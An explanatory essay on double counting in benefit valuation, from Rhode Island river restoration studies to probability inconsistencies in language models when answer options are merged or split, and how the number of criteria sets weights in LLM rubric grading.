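Different users of a river may give different answers to the manual's question, "Why do you care about that?" Johnston and Russell (2011), in *An operational structure for clarity in ecosystem service values*, therefore classify outcomes separately for each kind of beneficiary. Their procedure is meant for people with no training in natural or social science. Its central requirement is that the beneficiary would pay for more of an outcome even if every other output and condition of the ecosystem stayed the same.

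As a hypothetical example, the town's river restoration creates a wetland, which reduces flooding and removes nitrogen from the water. The drop in nitrogen increases the number of fish. Anglers use the river, some households drink from wells it feeds, and other people own houses on its banks.

The analyst first asks the anglers what they would pay for. They would not pay for more wetland if the floods, the nitrogen and the fish stayed the same, or for less nitrogen if the number of fish did not change. They would pay for more fish, so for them only the fish are final. The analyst then asks the households with wells the same questions. They would pay for less nitrogen whatever happened to the fish, because they drink the water. The owners of riverside houses would pay only for lower floods.

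The first three columns of figures show what each group would pay for an outcome if the other outcomes stayed the same. The last column shows the value an analyst would get by crediting each outcome with everything it leads to. All figures are in thousands of pounds a year.

| Outcome | Anglers | Households with wells | Riverside owners | Credited with everything it leads to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
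| More wetland | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Less nitrogen | 0 | 20 | 0 | 50 |
| More fish | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Lower floods | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Total | 30 | 20 | 50 | 230 |

The restoration is worth £100,000 a year to the three groups together. The last column gives £230,000 because it includes the fish three times, and the cleaner drinking water and the lower floods twice each. Removing nitrogen from the list because it is intermediate for the anglers would also be a mistake, since the total would then omit the households' £20,000.

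Boyd and Banzhaf treat flood control as a human benefit and the wetland as the final service that helps to provide it. The table instead classifies the wetland as intermediate, because flood height has its own entry. The town can include either the wetland or flood height in its total, but not both.

Some outcomes are both final and intermediate for the same person. Johnston, Schultz and colleagues (2013), in *Stated Preferences for Intermediate versus Final Ecosystem Services*, write a person's well-being as U(X, Y(X, Z)). X might be the number of fish in a river and Y the river's overall ecological condition. People value both, and the fish also improve the condition. Z matters only through Y. In Rhode Island, it could be a mussel that the public does not value directly but that contributes to the condition of the river. The gain from a small increase in X is then

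dU/dX = ∂U/∂X + (∂U/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X)

where ∂U/∂X is the gain from having more fish when the river's condition stays the same, and the product is the gain that comes from the better condition. Johnston and Russell's question picks out ∂U/∂X, which is all that the entry for fish should contain if the list also has an entry for condition. Suppose extra fish are worth £30 to someone in themselves and another £12 because they improve the river. If the analyst enters £42 for the fish and £12 for the river's condition, the total is £54 when it should be £42.

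### When the final outcome is missing

Deleting intermediate outcomes is safe only if the final ones are on the list. In *Indices of biotic integrity in stated preference valuation of aquatic ecosystem services*, Johnston, Segerson and colleagues (2011) point out that people who see only an intermediate outcome may not know what it leads to. If they don't care about it for its own sake, they may then say it is worth nothing to them. The researchers think people are more likely to guess what it leads to, and a wrong guess also distorts the value.

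The 2013 paper tested this with a survey about the Pawtuxet watershed in Rhode Island, where 22 dams kept migratory fish out of all 4,347 acres of possible habitat. Residents chose between two restoration plans and doing nothing. The plans differed in their cost, which was up to $25 a year per household, and in whether the public could walk and fish there. They also differed in the area they opened to fish, the chance that the fish run would still exist in 50 years, the number of fish large enough to catch, the number of common species that eat fish, and the river's ecological condition, scored from 0 to 100 by how close it was to its natural state. Focus groups had shown that people would pay for better condition even after taking everything else into account.

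Half of the 1,200 households received a version of the survey without the condition score, and 522 households in all returned usable answers. Johnston and colleagues used the choices to estimate what people would pay for each outcome. One extra percentage point in the fish run's chance of survival was worth $0.41 a year when the survey included the condition score and $0.77 when it did not. A one-point improvement in the score itself was worth $1.21. The $0.36 difference is about 0.3 times that amount, so people who were not shown the score chose as if each extra point of survival also improved the fish run's condition by about 0.3 points.

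Those guesses may be far from what ecologists would expect. Suppose a plan raises the chance of survival from 0 to 50 percent and improves the condition score by 5 points. At the prices from the full survey, the two gains are worth about $20 and $6, or $26 together. At the price from the shorter survey, the gain in survival alone is worth $38, which is what the full survey's prices would give for both gains if the condition score had risen by 15 points. An analyst who added a separate value for condition from another study to the $38 would count condition twice.

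The evidence is not strong. Of the six prices the two versions shared, only the one for survival differed significantly. If the six comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one such difference by luck is roughly one in four at the usual 5 percent level. Johnston and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot tell whether people really made these guesses or only chose as if they had. A follow-up by Johnston, Schultz and colleagues (2017) again got mixed results, but the estimated values generally changed when an intermediate outcome replaced a final one.

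*Using a final ecosystem goods and services approach to support policy analysis* (Sinha, Ringold and colleagues, 2018) describes how this problem arises in regulation. A limit on air pollution reduces the acid that falls on lakes. This changes the lakes' pH, which affects the fish and, in turn, the anglers. An ordinary angler cannot say what a change in pH is worth, so Sinha and colleagues recommend that scientists trace the policy's effects as far as the fish, and that anglers then value the fish. The list of goods also has to be complete for each group of users. Anglers enjoy the scenery as well, so if a policy improves both the fish and the scenery, a study that values only the fish will understate the policy's benefits.

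### Official guidance since 2024

The United Nations defines ecosystem services as the contributions that ecosystems make to the benefits people use, according to draft American guidance in DredgeWire's *Biden administration issues new guidance* (2023). This definition separates the service from the benefit, as Boyd and Banzhaf do and the Millennium Assessment does not.

The Office of Management and Budget published the final American guidance, *Guidance for Assessing Changes in Environmental and Ecosystem Services in Benefit-Cost Analysis*, in February 2024 as a companion to the government's two general circulars on cost-benefit analysis, A-4 and A-94. An appendix sets out causal pathways from types of rule to ecosystem services and gives hypothetical examples of how to avoid accounting pitfalls.

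Both circulars have since reverted to earlier versions. At the end of January 2025, President Trump issued an executive order withdrawing the Biden administration's revised guidance on cost-benefit analysis (Bogardus 2025, *Trump's 10-for-1 regs order jettisons rulemaking revamp*). The order revoked the 2023 version of Circular A-4, along with "all accompanying appendices, guidelines, and documents", and reinstated the 2003 version (quoted in EDGI, *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*). In April 2025, Vought's *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* replaced the 2023 version of Circular A-94 with the 1992 version.

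It is unclear whether the ecosystem guidance is still in force. The quoted passage does not name it, but "accompanying guidelines" could well include it. *Environmental and Ecosystem Services in Benefit–Cost Analysis*, an article that Duke University's Nicholas Institute lists under June 2025, still describes recent federal changes as clarifying how agencies should account for ecosystem services.

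In January 2026, the Environmental Protection Agency stopped considering the dollar value of health effects when it makes air pollution rules, according to Bloomberg Law's *Move to Mute Air Rule Health Costs Eases Deregulation* (2026). Health is a final outcome, and emissions matter to most people largely because they affect it. Someone who learns only how many tonnes of pollution a rule prevents has to guess the value of the health gains, much as the Rhode Island residents had to guess the condition of the river.

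### Four benefits of one disclosure rule

Suppose a government asks an AI model to assess a rule that would make health apps publish their error rates. The model lists four benefits: transparency, trust, adoption and user welfare, which it defines as better health. The list looks sensible, and each entry means something different. But the entries may form a chain:

published error rates → transparency → trust → adoption → better health

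People can see how often an app is wrong, so more of them trust it. As a result, 10,000 more people use one, and each gets £30 worth of better health a year. The total health gain is worth £300,000 a year, and the rule costs £500,000.

If the model values each entry by what it leads to, every entry gets £300,000. The benefits total £1.2 million, and the rule passes by £700,000. But only the health gain is final, and counting it alone gives a benefit of £300,000, so the rule fails by £200,000.

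Counting every link in the chain also favours policies that work indirectly. Suppose another rule would make companies correct the errors in their apps, also at a cost of £500,000 a year. It would produce health benefits worth £600,000 a year for existing users without changing transparency, trust or adoption. On the model's list, this rule has only one benefit, so its total is far lower than disclosure's. When the assessment counts only health, correcting the errors is worth twice as much as publishing them.

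The list could make a harmful rule look good. If the apps give bad advice, more trust leads to more users and worse health. A model that scores transparency, trust and adoption as good in themselves would count three benefits and one loss, even though the rule only does harm.

Trust may still deserve its own entry. To find out, the analyst can ask existing users whether they would pay to be able to trust the app more if their use of it and their health stayed the same. If 50,000 users would each pay £2 a year for the peace of mind, they value trust partly for its own sake, and its entry should be £100,000. The £300,000 health gain that trust produces through adoption stays under health. If the model had defined user welfare broadly enough to include peace of mind, trust would need no separate entry.

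Transparency may also lead somewhere that the chain leaves out. Researchers might use the published error rates to find faults, which the companies then fix, improving the health of existing users by £150,000 a year. Transparency is still only a means here, but an analyst who deleted it before asking what it leads to would miss this gain. (Some citizens might also value disclosure for its own sake, because they believe they have a right to know. The analyst could test for that in the same way as for trust.)

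| What the total includes | Benefits | Benefits minus the £500,000 cost |
|---|---|---|
| All four entries, each credited with what it leads to | £1,200,000 | +£700,000 |
| Better health for new users | £300,000 | −£200,000 |
| The same, plus peace of mind | £400,000 | −£100,000 |
| The same, plus better health for existing users when companies fix faults | £550,000 | +£50,000 |

The rule passes after all, though by much less than the model's list suggested. Correcting the errors would still do more good for the same cost. Simply deleting the three intermediate entries would have led the government to reject a worthwhile rule.

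Removing near-duplicates, entries that add almost no new information to the list, would not have fixed the original list. Suppose the model had also listed "user confidence" and valued it at £300,000. A program that compares the meaning of entries might merge it with "trust", which would reduce the total from £1.5 million to £1.2 million, still four times the health gain. The program would keep trust and adoption separate because they differ in meaning, since people can trust an app they never use. It might also merge "fewer wrong diagnoses in children" with "fewer wrong diagnoses in adults", which have nearly identical wording but are separate benefits to different people.

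Finding a chain, in which one outcome helps produce another, requires knowing what causes what. Someone has to know how bread is made to see that the price of a loaf includes the wheat, and how a task is done to see that a grading rubric gives points both for a step and for the result that depends on it. Correlations are as poor a guide to chains as they were to overlap. Trust and adoption, which form a chain, may rise together, but so may irrigation and hydroelectric power, which both belong in the total.

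## What language models do when answer options are merged or split

An analyst can check whether the list of answer options affects an AI model's judgment by asking about the same event twice, once as a single option and once as several. Suppose a model gives fallen trees a 0.20 chance of causing the next flood and a burst embankment a 0.10 chance. If the flood can have only one cause, the model should give the option "fallen trees or a burst embankment" a 0.30 chance. Any other answer is inconsistent, whatever the true chances are, so a program can generate thousands of test questions without knowing the correct answers.

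The studies below all concern probabilities, so their results apply to the part of a total that multiplies a loss by its chance of happening. They don't show what a model does with importance weights or money values when someone merges two categories.

### Two measures of inconsistency

Noh, Hong and Kang (2026), in *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A*, use two measures. The additivity error describes a single merged option:

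additivity error = p(A or B) − [P(A) + P(B)]

P is the probability on the original list and p is the probability on the regrouped list. A negative error means that the merged option gets too little. The partition violation covers the whole regrouped list:

partition violation = ½ × Σ |p(entry) − sum of P over the original options in that entry|

Probability that goes missing from one entry turns up in another, so the sum counts it twice, and the ½ corrects for this.

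In one of the worst cases, a model had to say how many beds a picture showed. The correct answer was 1. With the original answer options, the model gave a probability of 0.95 to "1", 0.04 to "2" and almost nothing to "0" or "3". The researchers then merged "1" and "3" into one option.

| Entry on the regrouped list | Original probabilities, added up | Model's new answer |
|---|---|---|
| "1 or 3" | 0.95 | 0.22 |
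| "0" | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| "2" | 0.04 | 0.74 |

The model had been almost certain of the right answer but now chose a wrong one. The additivity error is 0.22 − 0.95, or −0.73. The partition violation is half of 0.73 + 0.04 + 0.70, or about 0.74.

Positive and negative additivity errors cancel out over many questions, but partition violations do not, because they are never negative. Partition violations also reflect inconsistencies unrelated to merging, such as answers that change with the order of the options.

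### Merged options in questions about images

The model in the example is a decision model. It returns a probability for each answer option instead of text, so that other software can act on the numbers. Noh and colleagues tested five such models, with 0.85 to 26 billion parameters, on 1,050 questions about images, each with three to six options. They created 3,427 merged options by joining the texts of randomly chosen options with "or".

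In the smallest model, the probability of a merged option was on average 11.5 percentage points lower than the sum of its members' probabilities. In 31 percent of cases, it was at least 5 points lower than that of its most likely member alone. The average gap was about as large on questions the model had originally answered correctly (11.0 points) as on those it had answered incorrectly (12.2 points), so lack of knowledge does not explain it. If software acts whenever a probability exceeds 0.5, merging also reverses its decision for 18.6 percent of the merged options.

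The three middle-sized models had average gaps of about 9 points, and the largest had a gap of 5.4. Larger models may do better, but the gap did not shrink as size increased from 0.85 to 8.4 billion parameters, and only one model was larger than that.

The junior doctors' estimates shifted in the same direction. They gave a group of diagnoses a lower probability under one heading than in total when the list named each one. A tendency to give every option an equal share could explain this kind of gap, because merging turns two options into one. But it cannot explain why a merged option gets a lower probability than one of its members got when listed separately. Merging shortens the list, which raises each option's equal share, and the merged option also covers everything that member does.

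A model may give a merged option less probability than one of its parts because it averages the parts' strengths instead of adding them. Noh and colleagues define an option's strength as its probability divided by the total probability of the options that stay unmerged. Suppose A has a probability of 0.40, B has 0.10, and the two unmerged options total 0.50. The strengths of A and B are then 0.8 and 0.2. A consistent model would add them to get 1.0, which gives "A or B" a probability of 0.50. A model that took their geometric mean, 0.4, would give "A or B" a probability of only 0.29, less than A alone.

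For the smallest model, the geometric mean predicted the strength of merged options with less than half the error of the sum (0.54 against 1.13 on a logarithmic scale). The sum was the least accurate of the four predictions in every model with a reported comparison. People also sometimes average when they judge by resemblance.

Training the smallest model on the correct answers raised its accuracy from 60.8 to 66.6 percent but made it less consistent. The average gap grew from 11.5 to 12.3 points, and the partition violation rose from 14.8 to 19.3. This kind of training makes a model more confident on each question separately, but nothing in it links the answer for "A or B" to the answers for A and B. However, a version of the training that also kept the 8.4-billion-parameter model close to its earlier answers lowered its violation from 15.0 to 11.5.

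### One target for every grouping

Noh and colleagues propose a remedy called CORE, which links the answers during training. It first sets one target probability for each original option. The target combines the untrained model's answer, weighted at 70 percent, with the correct answer, weighted at 30 percent and slightly softened so that wrong options keep a little probability. CORE then adds up these same targets for every regrouped version of the question.

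Suppose the untrained model gives 0.50, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.10 to options A to D, and A is correct. The targets are about 0.64, 0.14, 0.14 and 0.07. If the question offers a merged option, the target is 0.78 for "A or B" and 0.29 for "B or C". Training moves the model's answers towards these targets. A model that matched every target would have no partition violation on the training questions.

On new questions, CORE cut the smallest model's violation from 14.8 to 5.8 points and raised its accuracy to 67.1 percent. About 2.4 of the remaining points would appear even if the model added perfectly, because it is sensitive to option order. A threshold of 0.5 gave inconsistent decisions for 7.4 percent of merged options, down from 18.6 percent.

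Much of the improvement came from training on regrouped questions. The best conventional method had a violation of 9.4 when it trained on the same questions, and it was 1.8 points more accurate than CORE. The shared target accounts for the rest of the improvement. The target still worked without correct answers, giving a violation of 5.5, although accuracy was lower.

A model can also look consistent by spreading its probability evenly over the original options and giving each merged option the matching share. CORE's gains did not come from this, because the model's average confidence in its top answer hardly changed. The gains mostly held with new wordings such as "either" and "any of", but the violation was 11.7 when a slash replaced "or". Some answers got worse. In one question, the trained model gave "1.0 or 0.002" a probability of 0.72, although the two separate options totaled 0.16.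 The researchers chose CORE's settings using the same questions they evaluated it on, which may make the results look slightly better than they are.

If the software stores a list of the original options that each merged option contains, a simpler remedy is to give the model the original question and add its answers for those options. This necessarily removes the inconsistency, and it raised the untrained model's accuracy from 60.8 to 63.6 percent when the software averaged over three orders. CORE is more useful when someone else writes the options, but Noh and colleagues did not test it on an entry such as "left half", which covers several options without listing them.

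### Broad categories that do not list their members

Most taxonomies use headings that do not list what they cover. "Environment", for example, does not mention water quality. Joy (2026), in *Do System One Decisions Add Up?*, tested such headings on text with two decision models, a commercial one called Jev and an open one called Laya. In one of the three datasets, each customer request belongs to one of 150 specific intents, which are grouped under ten domains. Joy asked each model for the probability of every domain and, separately, of every intent, then added up the intent probabilities within each domain.

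The two sets of domain probabilities should match. Across the datasets, the average partition violation, which measures the mismatch on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.22 to 0.35 for Jev and from 0.42 to 0.69 for Laya. Some of this mismatch may reflect real ambiguity, because a short domain name can suggest a different boundary for the domain than its intents do.

Laya's software also adjusts the model's confidence to the number of options. It leaves the odds almost unchanged on a list of six to ten options but squares them on a list of eleven or more, so odds of 3 to 1 stay close to 3 to 1 among ten domains but become 9 to 1 among 150 intents. This adjustment cannot fully explain the mismatch, because Laya's mismatch was still at least 0.42 in a dataset with 18 categories and 60 labels, where both lists get the same adjustment.

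Neither level of detail was reliably better. Joy also had the models judge the probability of each intent within its domain, then multiplied that by the domain's probability. Compared with asking about all 150 intents at once, this lowered Jev's accuracy by 22.9 percentage points and raised Laya's by 21.3. An analyst has to test a particular model to find the best level of detail for it.

### Three labels, one question at a time

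The parts have so far shared a list, which made their probabilities sum to 1. Asking about each part separately removes that constraint, as it did for the physicians. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, put separate questions to Jev and to Qwen3.8-27B, an open general-purpose language model. They used 160 short texts, each with three possible labels, only one of which applied. The labels could be, for example, that a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it, or does neither. For each label, the models judged whether it applied, whether it did not apply, and whether one of the other two applied.

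On average, Jev's probabilities for the three labels summed to 1.14 and Qwen's to 0.71. Jev's summed to more than 1 for 159 of the 160 texts. If the labels were three possible floods, exactly one of which would happen, and each flood would cost £10 million, the expected cost would be £10 million. Multiplying each separately given probability by £10 million and adding the results would give £11.4 million with Jev's average total and £7.1 million with Qwen's.

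Both models also gave "X or Y" a lower probability than the sum of their probabilities for X and Y, Jev by 0.137 and Qwen by 0.041. Because one label in three applies, consistent answers must average 1/3 for a single label and 2/3 for a pair. Jev's single labels averaged 0.047 too high and its pairs 0.043 too low. The gap compares two single labels with one pair, so about two thirds of Jev's gap comes from the single labels. Qwen's single labels averaged 0.095 too low and its pairs 0.232 too low, and its gap is smaller only because these large errors partly cancel.

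The third comparison tests unpacking, which means replacing "not X" with "either Y or Z" when both describe the same event. Support theory predicts a higher probability for the version that names the parts, but both models gave it a lower one, by 0.050 for Jev and 0.063 for Qwen. People also give lower probabilities when the named parts are atypical, so this contrast with people is weaker than it seems. Li and colleagues used only one wording for each question and acknowledge that their results may partly reflect sensitivity to wording.

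### How to read out a probability

Probabilities can be obtained from a general language model in several ways, whereas a decision model has one official output. Qwen's figures above come from its first-token probabilities, which are how likely each word is to begin its reply. The researchers take the probability of "yes" relative to "no". They also had Qwen write its probabilities as numbers. The table shows the average totals. The written total for three labels, 1.03, is calculated from the reported average for a single label.

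| Should sum to 1 | Jev | Qwen, first word | Qwen, written number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labels, asked separately | 1.14 | 0.71 | 1.03 |
| "The label is X" and "the label is not X" | 1.05 | 0.74 | 1.05 |

Qwen errs in opposite directions depending on how it gives its probabilities. With first-word probabilities, it rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. With written numbers, it rejected both in only 10 pairs but accepted both in 47. The averages for written numbers look good partly because errors cancel. The sum of a pair still missed 1 by 0.122 on average, about twice Jev's 0.064. Only 12 percent of pairs missed by more than 0.1, compared with 19 percent of Jev's, but those pairs missed by much more than Jev's did. The written numbers were also coarse, with 70 percent either 0.05 or 0.95.

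Noh and colleagues found a similar dependence in Qwen3-VL-2B, a small general model that accepts images. Its partition violation was 21.7 points when they read the probability of each option's letter and 37.3 points when the model wrote out the option's text. When an option was "5 or 8", the model often wrote only "8", which was not on the list. With letters, its average additivity error was only −1.0, because most of its inconsistency came from the order of the options.

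*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) asked 15 models for the chance that a share's return the next day would fall in each of four ranges, or in a combination of them, with one question per session. It measured inconsistency by the profit that someone could guarantee by betting against the answers. Making the answers consistent would require changing at least one by that amount, but none by more. The profit averaged about 0.2 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B, the most consistent model, and 20 points for Mistral Small 3.2.

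Telling GPT-OSS-120B how often past returns had fallen in each range made its answers more consistent, but instructing it to count the returns itself and start from those proportions made them much less consistent. Irrelevant details in the prompt could increase the inconsistency tenfold. In one set of answers, two adjacent ranges received probabilities of 0.40 and 0.38 separately but 0.82 when merged, which is more than their sum of 0.78.

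The sign of the error depends on the model and on the method for reading out its probabilities, so applying a fixed correction, such as adding 11 points to every merged option, would be a mistake. An analyst has to measure the error for the specific model and method in use.

### Evidence from stronger models

Early results suggested that language models would repeat human errors. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) found human-like deviations from the rules of probability in GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two versions of LLaMA-2. The deviations were smaller in the larger models. Later models do better on some of these rules. Li and colleagues cite a comparison of GPT-5 with people, in which the model's probabilities for an event and its opposite summed almost exactly to 1.

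No one seems to have published a test of merged options on the strongest general-purpose models of late 2026. The closest evidence concerns conjunctions, where "A and B" can never be more likely than B. In *OptimismBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 never broke this rule in English. But the same models failed 29 to 33 percent of checks on whether a probability moves in the right direction as some factor in the question increases, so passing one consistency test is poor evidence that a model will pass another.

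Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, asked GPT-6.1-sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash about "A and B" and about B, either together or in separate conversations. Asking separately raised the estimate for "A and B" relative to the estimate for B by 2.3 to 3.4 percentage points. The effect was statistically reliable but below the 5 points that Jhang had set in advance as the smallest difference that would matter. Asking together may help because the model can compare its answers before giving them.

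Four other models, most of them smaller, judged three options of which exactly one was true. When Jhang asked about each option separately, the totals averaged 100.3 percent, with none of the excess that physicians showed. Individual totals still differed from 100 percent, and scaling each set of answers to 100 cut the average error from 8.4 to 7.0 points. Jhang also asked about all three options at once and told the models to make their answers sum to 100. This method was less accurate, with an error of 8.7 points even after scaling.

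## How the number of criteria sets the weights in rubric scoring

Language models now grade other models' answers, often with a rubric, a list of written criteria such as "states the correct dose" or "names a source". The grading model checks the answer against each criterion, and a program combines the results into one score. Researchers use these scores to rank models and select good answers. Some also use them as rewards in reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce answers that score well. A rubric divides what it grades into categories, so its author's choice of categories can decide which answer scores higher.

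### Each topic's share of the score

In *Not All Criteria Matter*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) calculate an answer's score by adding up its results on each criterion, counting 1 if the answer satisfies the criterion and 0 if it does not. Many methods give each of the n criteria the same weight, 1/n, so a topic with m criteria determines m/n of the score.

Splitting a topic into several criteria can therefore change which answer scores highest, just as splitting environment into three categories changed the town's choice between the river and the clinic.

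The number of criteria in real rubrics varies widely between topics. The rubrics for DRACO, a benchmark of 100 research questions, contain 3,934 criteria in total. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation*, report how many fall into each of four sections.

| Section | Criteria | Share of all criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 2,048 | 52% |
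| Breadth and depth | 855 | 22% |
| Presentation | 556 | 14% |
| Citation | 475 | 12% |

These would be the sections' shares of the weight if every criterion counted equally. But DRACO gives each criterion its own number of points, so a section's contribution to the score depends on both its number of criteria and their points, as Wu and colleagues note. If factual criteria averaged 10 points and all others averaged 5, factual accuracy would have 68 percent of the points. If the averages were reversed, it would have 35 percent.

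A criterion's weight also depends on how many criteria are in its rubric. DRACO's rubrics have between 16 and 77 criteria per question, and each question counts equally in a model's average score. If every criterion in a rubric were worth the same number of points, each would make up 6.3 percent of a question's score on the shortest rubric and 1.3 percent on the longest.

Of DRACO's criteria, 415 describe faults and have negative points. Wu and colleagues have a judge grade each criterion from 0 (absent) to 4 (fully present) and calculate

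score = 100 × sum of (points × grade) / (4 × sum of the positive points)

In their example, an answer gets grades of 4 and 2 on criteria worth 10 and 5 points, and a grade of 3 on a fault worth −10. Its score is 100 × (50 − 30)/60, or 33.3. If the rubric's author splits the 10-point criterion into three that are worth 10 points each, and the answer gets a 4 on all of them, the score rises to 71.4. If the author instead splits the fault into three, each still worth −10 points and graded 3, the score falls to −66.7. Splitting a positive criterion also increases the denominator, so the score can never exceed 100, but splitting a fault leaves the denominator unchanged, so the score has no lower limit.

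Long rubrics also reduce the penalty for failing an essential criterion. An answer that fails one of 20 equally weighted criteria keeps 95 percent of the score, however important that criterion was. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, measured this in 60 rubrics written by human experts. They had GPT-5.5 simulate a panel of five experts for each task and vote on which criteria were essential. On average, an answer could fail the essential criterion with the least weight and still keep 95 percent of the score. In 10 of the 48 rubrics where they could compare the weights with the panel's ranking, the criteria with more weight tended to be the ones the panel considered less essential. Because the panel was simulated, the human experts' weights may have been right in some of these cases.

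Criteria with equal weights can still have unequal influence when the judge gives graded scores instead of a yes or no. Suppose the judge gives an average score of 0.9 to answers that name the right capital and 0.1 to those that don't, but on "is engaging" gives an average of 0.6 to engaging answers and 0.4 to dull ones. The gaps are 0.8 and 0.2, so naming the capital has four times the influence. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, show that a criterion's expected influence is its weight multiplied by this gap. Splitting a criterion can therefore increase a topic's influence even if the rubric's author divides the weight correctly, because a judge may be more decisive about "mentions flood protection" than about "covers the environment".

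Rescaling the scores to equalise the gaps did not help in Fan and colleagues' experiment. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the proportion of answer groups ranked fully correctly fell from 75.3 to 70.3 percent on one dataset, partly because dividing by a small gap also magnifies the noise in the scores. But they define the correct ranking as the one that puts answers satisfying more criteria first. Splitting a criterion can also change the correct ranking, so their results cannot show whether a topic has too many criteria.

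### Comparing criteria in pairs

Yang and colleagues give two cases in which equal weights reward the worse answer. In the first, a wrong answer with a heading and a friendly closing outscores one that correctly names Paris as the capital of France. In the second, a less informative answer outscores one that explains both the benefits and drawbacks of longer hours, because its recommendation satisfies three overlapping criteria.

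Yang and colleagues argue that asking a model for the weights directly is unreliable because the model has to judge the whole rubric at once and turn its judgment into numbers. In their method, importance-aware weighting, the model makes simpler judgments. It is given the user's question, the full rubric and two of the criteria, and chooses which of the two should carry more weight, or neither. It then answers again with the two criteria in the opposite order. If it picks the same criterion both times, the program records that criterion as α times as important as the other, with the same α for every pair. Otherwise, the program records a tie.

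A program then turns the comparisons into weights. Suppose α is 2 and the model picks A over both B and C, and B over C. The program records this table, in which each number shows how many times as important the row's criterion is as the column's.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

Next it looks for weights that make the following true in all three rows. When each number in a row is multiplied by the weight of its column's criterion, the products add up to the same multiple of the row's own weight. The weights 0.49, 0.31 and 0.20 do this, with a multiple of about 3.05. These weights are the table's principal eigenvector, and the Analytic Hierarchy Process calculates weights the same way.

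If the comparisons were perfectly consistent, the multiple would equal the number of criteria, 3. Here it is slightly higher because the comparisons conflict. If A is twice as important as B and B is twice as important as C, then A should be four times as important as C, but the table lists it as only twice as important. When the inconsistency exceeds a threshold, the model is shown its earlier judgments and reasons and compares every pair again. The program keeps the new comparisons only if they are more consistent.

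Yang and colleagues tested the method on six benchmarks made up of pairs of answers, each labelled to show which answer is better. All the weighting methods used the same criteria and the same yes-or-no judgments. The table gives the percentage of pairs for which the better answer got the higher score, with ties counting as half. (RRD is an earlier method that bases its weights on correlations.)

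| Benchmark | Equal weights | Weights assigned directly | RRD | Importance-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 77.1 | 77.8 | 78.0 | 79.5 |
| ResearchQA | 58.3 | 58.9 | 61.0 | 61.2 |
| JudgeBench | 76.2 | 77.0 | 77.2 | 78.3 |
| RM-Bench, chat | 74.0 | 73.1 | 76.0 | 76.9 |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 80.5 | 80.2 | 81.5 | 81.8 |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 72.0 | 72.3 | 74.4 | 76.2 |

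Importance-aware weighting beat equal weights by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points, while assigning weights directly helped a little on four benchmarks and hurt on two. The comparison somewhat favors the new method because the researchers chose α and the consistency threshold separately for each benchmark. However, every α they tried from 2 upwards beat RRD on average across the four benchmarks where they compared α values. The method also takes a lot of computation. A rubric with 20 criteria needs 380 comparisons, and twice as many if the model has to repeat them.

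Importance-aware weights also helped in training. Yang and colleagues used the scores as rewards for Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, and measured how often a judge preferred its answers to reference answers, adjusting for length. The rate rose from 16.7 percent before training to 19.1 percent with equal weights and 23.5 percent with importance-aware weights.

### Dividing one criterion into three

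A reader can check the method for split invariance by hand. Suppose a rubric for grading advice to the town has one criterion each for health, environment and cost, and the model rates them equally important. Then every entry in the comparison table is 1, and each criterion gets a weight of one third.

The author now splits environment into three equally important criteria: water quality, wildlife and flood protection. To keep environment's total weight at one third, each must get one ninth, a third of the weight of health or cost. But the model can only output that one of two criteria is more important, or that neither is. The table below shows the total weight of the three environmental criteria for each judgment and three values of α.

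| Model's judgment | α = 2 | α = 3 | α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each part is as important as health or cost | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Health and cost are each more important than any part | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.23 |

If the author splits environment into three parts, their combined weight stays at one third only if the model ranks them below the other criteria and α, the ratio of the higher weight to the lower, is 3. With two parts, α has to be 2. No fixed ratio works for both splits, so importance-aware weighting is not split invariant.

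Yang and colleagues instruct the model to answer "neutral" unless the user's question favours one of the criteria, so ties are likely. When all the comparisons are ties, the total weight of environment rises to 0.60, as it does under equal weights. The consistency check does not catch this, because it only tests whether the comparisons on one list agree with each other, and ties agree perfectly. Testing split invariance requires comparing two lists.

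Another instruction, to rank a "vague umbrella" criterion below a specific and unique one, could make the effect larger. "Covers the environment" might rank below more specific criteria on health and cost, which would give it a weight of 0.20 when α is 2. After the split, the three parts are specific and unique, so the model might rate them equal to health and cost, which would triple the topic's weight to 0.60.

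The same instruction also has the model rank duplicates lower, which works better. If a rubric states one requirement in three ways and the model ranks each version below the other criteria, an α of 3 gives the three versions the combined weight of a single criterion. An α of 2 only partly corrects the overcounting.

Even with perfect weights, splitting a criterion could still change the score, because the judge gives a yes-or-no verdict on each criterion and no partial credit. An answer that covers water quality and wildlife but not floods gets 0 on a criterion that requires all three. If that criterion is split into three, each with a third of the weight, the same answer gets two thirds of the credit.

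Weights derived from data can also depend on how many criteria measure the same thing. *Transforming User-Defined Criteria into Explainable Indicators with an Integrated LLM-AHP System* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) starts with two groups of texts, such as product reviews with many and few helpful votes. A model scores every text on each criterion, and the program measures how much the two groups' scores differ. It then compares these differences in pairs and derives the weights from the principal eigenvector of the resulting matrix. If an author replaces one criterion with three that each separate the groups as well as the original did, each of the three gets the same weight relative to the other criteria as the original had, so together they get three times as much. The method measures how well each criterion separates the groups, but it doesn't account for the possibility that the three may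 provide the same information.

### Fixing the total for each category

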